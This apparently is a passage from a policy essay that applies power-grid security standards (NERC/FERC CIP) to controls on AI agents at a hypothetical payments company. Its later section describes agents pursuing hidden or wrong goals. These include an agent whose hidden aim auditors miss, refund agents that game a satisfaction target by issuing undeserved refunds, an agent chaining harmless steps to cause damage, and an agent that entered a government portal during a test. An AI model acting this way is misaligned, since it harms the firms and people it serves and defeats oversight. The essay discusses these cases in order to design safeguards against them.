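Many utilities can recover compliance costs through rates that a state regulator approves. If a utility with a million customers spends $6 million a year on compliance, each customer pays an extra 50 cents a month and usually has no other utility to switch to.

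The payments company has no such protection. Suppose it processes a billion payments a year and makes one cent of profit on each, for a total of $10 million. Spending $3 million on controls for its agents would take 30% of that profit. If it raised its prices to cover the controls, customers could move to a competitor without them. Many companies already doubt that their agents are worth the money. According to Duprey, the research firm Gartner expects businesses to cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027, partly because of rising costs and unclear value.

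A binding rule would remove much of this disadvantage, because domestic competitors would have to pay too. Such rules can coexist with competition, since many power plants sell electricity in competitive markets and still have to comply with grid reliability standards. Competition can even help, because it gives the payments company a strong reason to automate its checks, whereas a utility that earns a return on whatever it invests has little reason to look for a cheaper control.

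Foreign competitors and company size would remain problems. A firm with a tenth of the payments company's business would make $1 million a year and could not afford controls that cost $3 million. A regulator could follow NERC, which has a lighter category for small plants, and require little of a small firm unless its agents could reach a system that many others depend on.

Ball proposes an incentive in place of guaranteed cost recovery. Developers could opt into oversight by a government-authorised private body and, in return, gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models. This might make oversight worth paying for, but some victims would lose the chance to recover their losses from the developer. Ball would also let several such bodies compete, which could tempt them to be lenient, though the proposal includes safeguards against that. The incentive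 would not help the payments company, which uses models but does not develop them.

Companies that compete on price have less reason than utilities to follow voluntary rules, so the difference in who pays for compliance strengthens the case for compulsory rules for critical agents.

### When the authorised agent is the danger

FERC describes most of the CIP standards as protection against "compromise", unauthorised access or unauthorised changes. These terms fit an outside attacker or an employee who abuses a login. The standards also address careless and hostile staff through training, background checks and limits on access. But they rely heavily on a company's ability to decide whom to trust and keep everyone else out.

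An agent can pass every identity check and still pursue the wrong goal. Ball lists aligning an AI system's objectives with those of its users among the problems researchers have not solved, and thinks they may never solve it perfectly. The 2025 experiment by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues showed that auditors who can only exchange messages with a model may miss its hidden aim. If the payments company tested an agent only this way, it could sign a valid grant for an agent whose real objective it did not know. The researchers created the hidden aim on purpose, so the experiment does not show how often such aims arise by accident.

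An agent's goal can be wrong without being hostile. Suppose the payments company tells its refund agents to raise customer satisfaction, and they learn that generous refunds do this best. They issue a million refunds in a month, of which 40,000, averaging $40 each, go to customers who did not deserve them, so the company loses $1.6 million a month. An auditor who checked only for unauthorised actions would find nothing wrong, because every refund is below the $500 limit, every agent has a valid credential, and the log is complete and accurate.

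Calculations that assume random errors would also be wrong for an agent with a harmful goal. Suppose the server agent can choose among 120 setting changes, one of which would do far more damage than the rest. If it makes a random mistake once in every 1,000 changes, it will pick the worst one about once in 120,000. At seven changes a day, that is about once in 47 years. An agent that wanted to cause damage could pick it on the first day. Assante's 2009 warning about intelligent attackers applies too, except that this attacker would already have the company's permission.

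The best protection is the worst-case test based on NERC's rules for remedial action schemes, because its result does not depend on why an agent acts. The review would have to go further than NERC's, which mainly tests the failure of one component at a time. An agent with a harmful goal could combine several individually harmless actions or wait until another system was out of service. Reviewers would need to test such sequences too, and the gateway would have to block those the company could not tolerate.

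An agent may also be an insider at one organisation and an outsider at another. The agent that entered an Australian government portal in June 2026 was working on a test that OpenAI was running. It is unclear from the incident whether the agent had a wrong goal or pursued a legitimate one too far. Either way, the portal needed a stronger boundary to keep the agent out, and OpenAI needed one to limit where its agent could go. An electronic security perimeter does both because it controls traffic in both directions.

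The parts of the CIP standards that limit what someone can do therefore carry over to AI agents better than the parts that establish whom to trust. For example, a spending cap inside the refund tool works equally well whatever the agent is trying to achieve.
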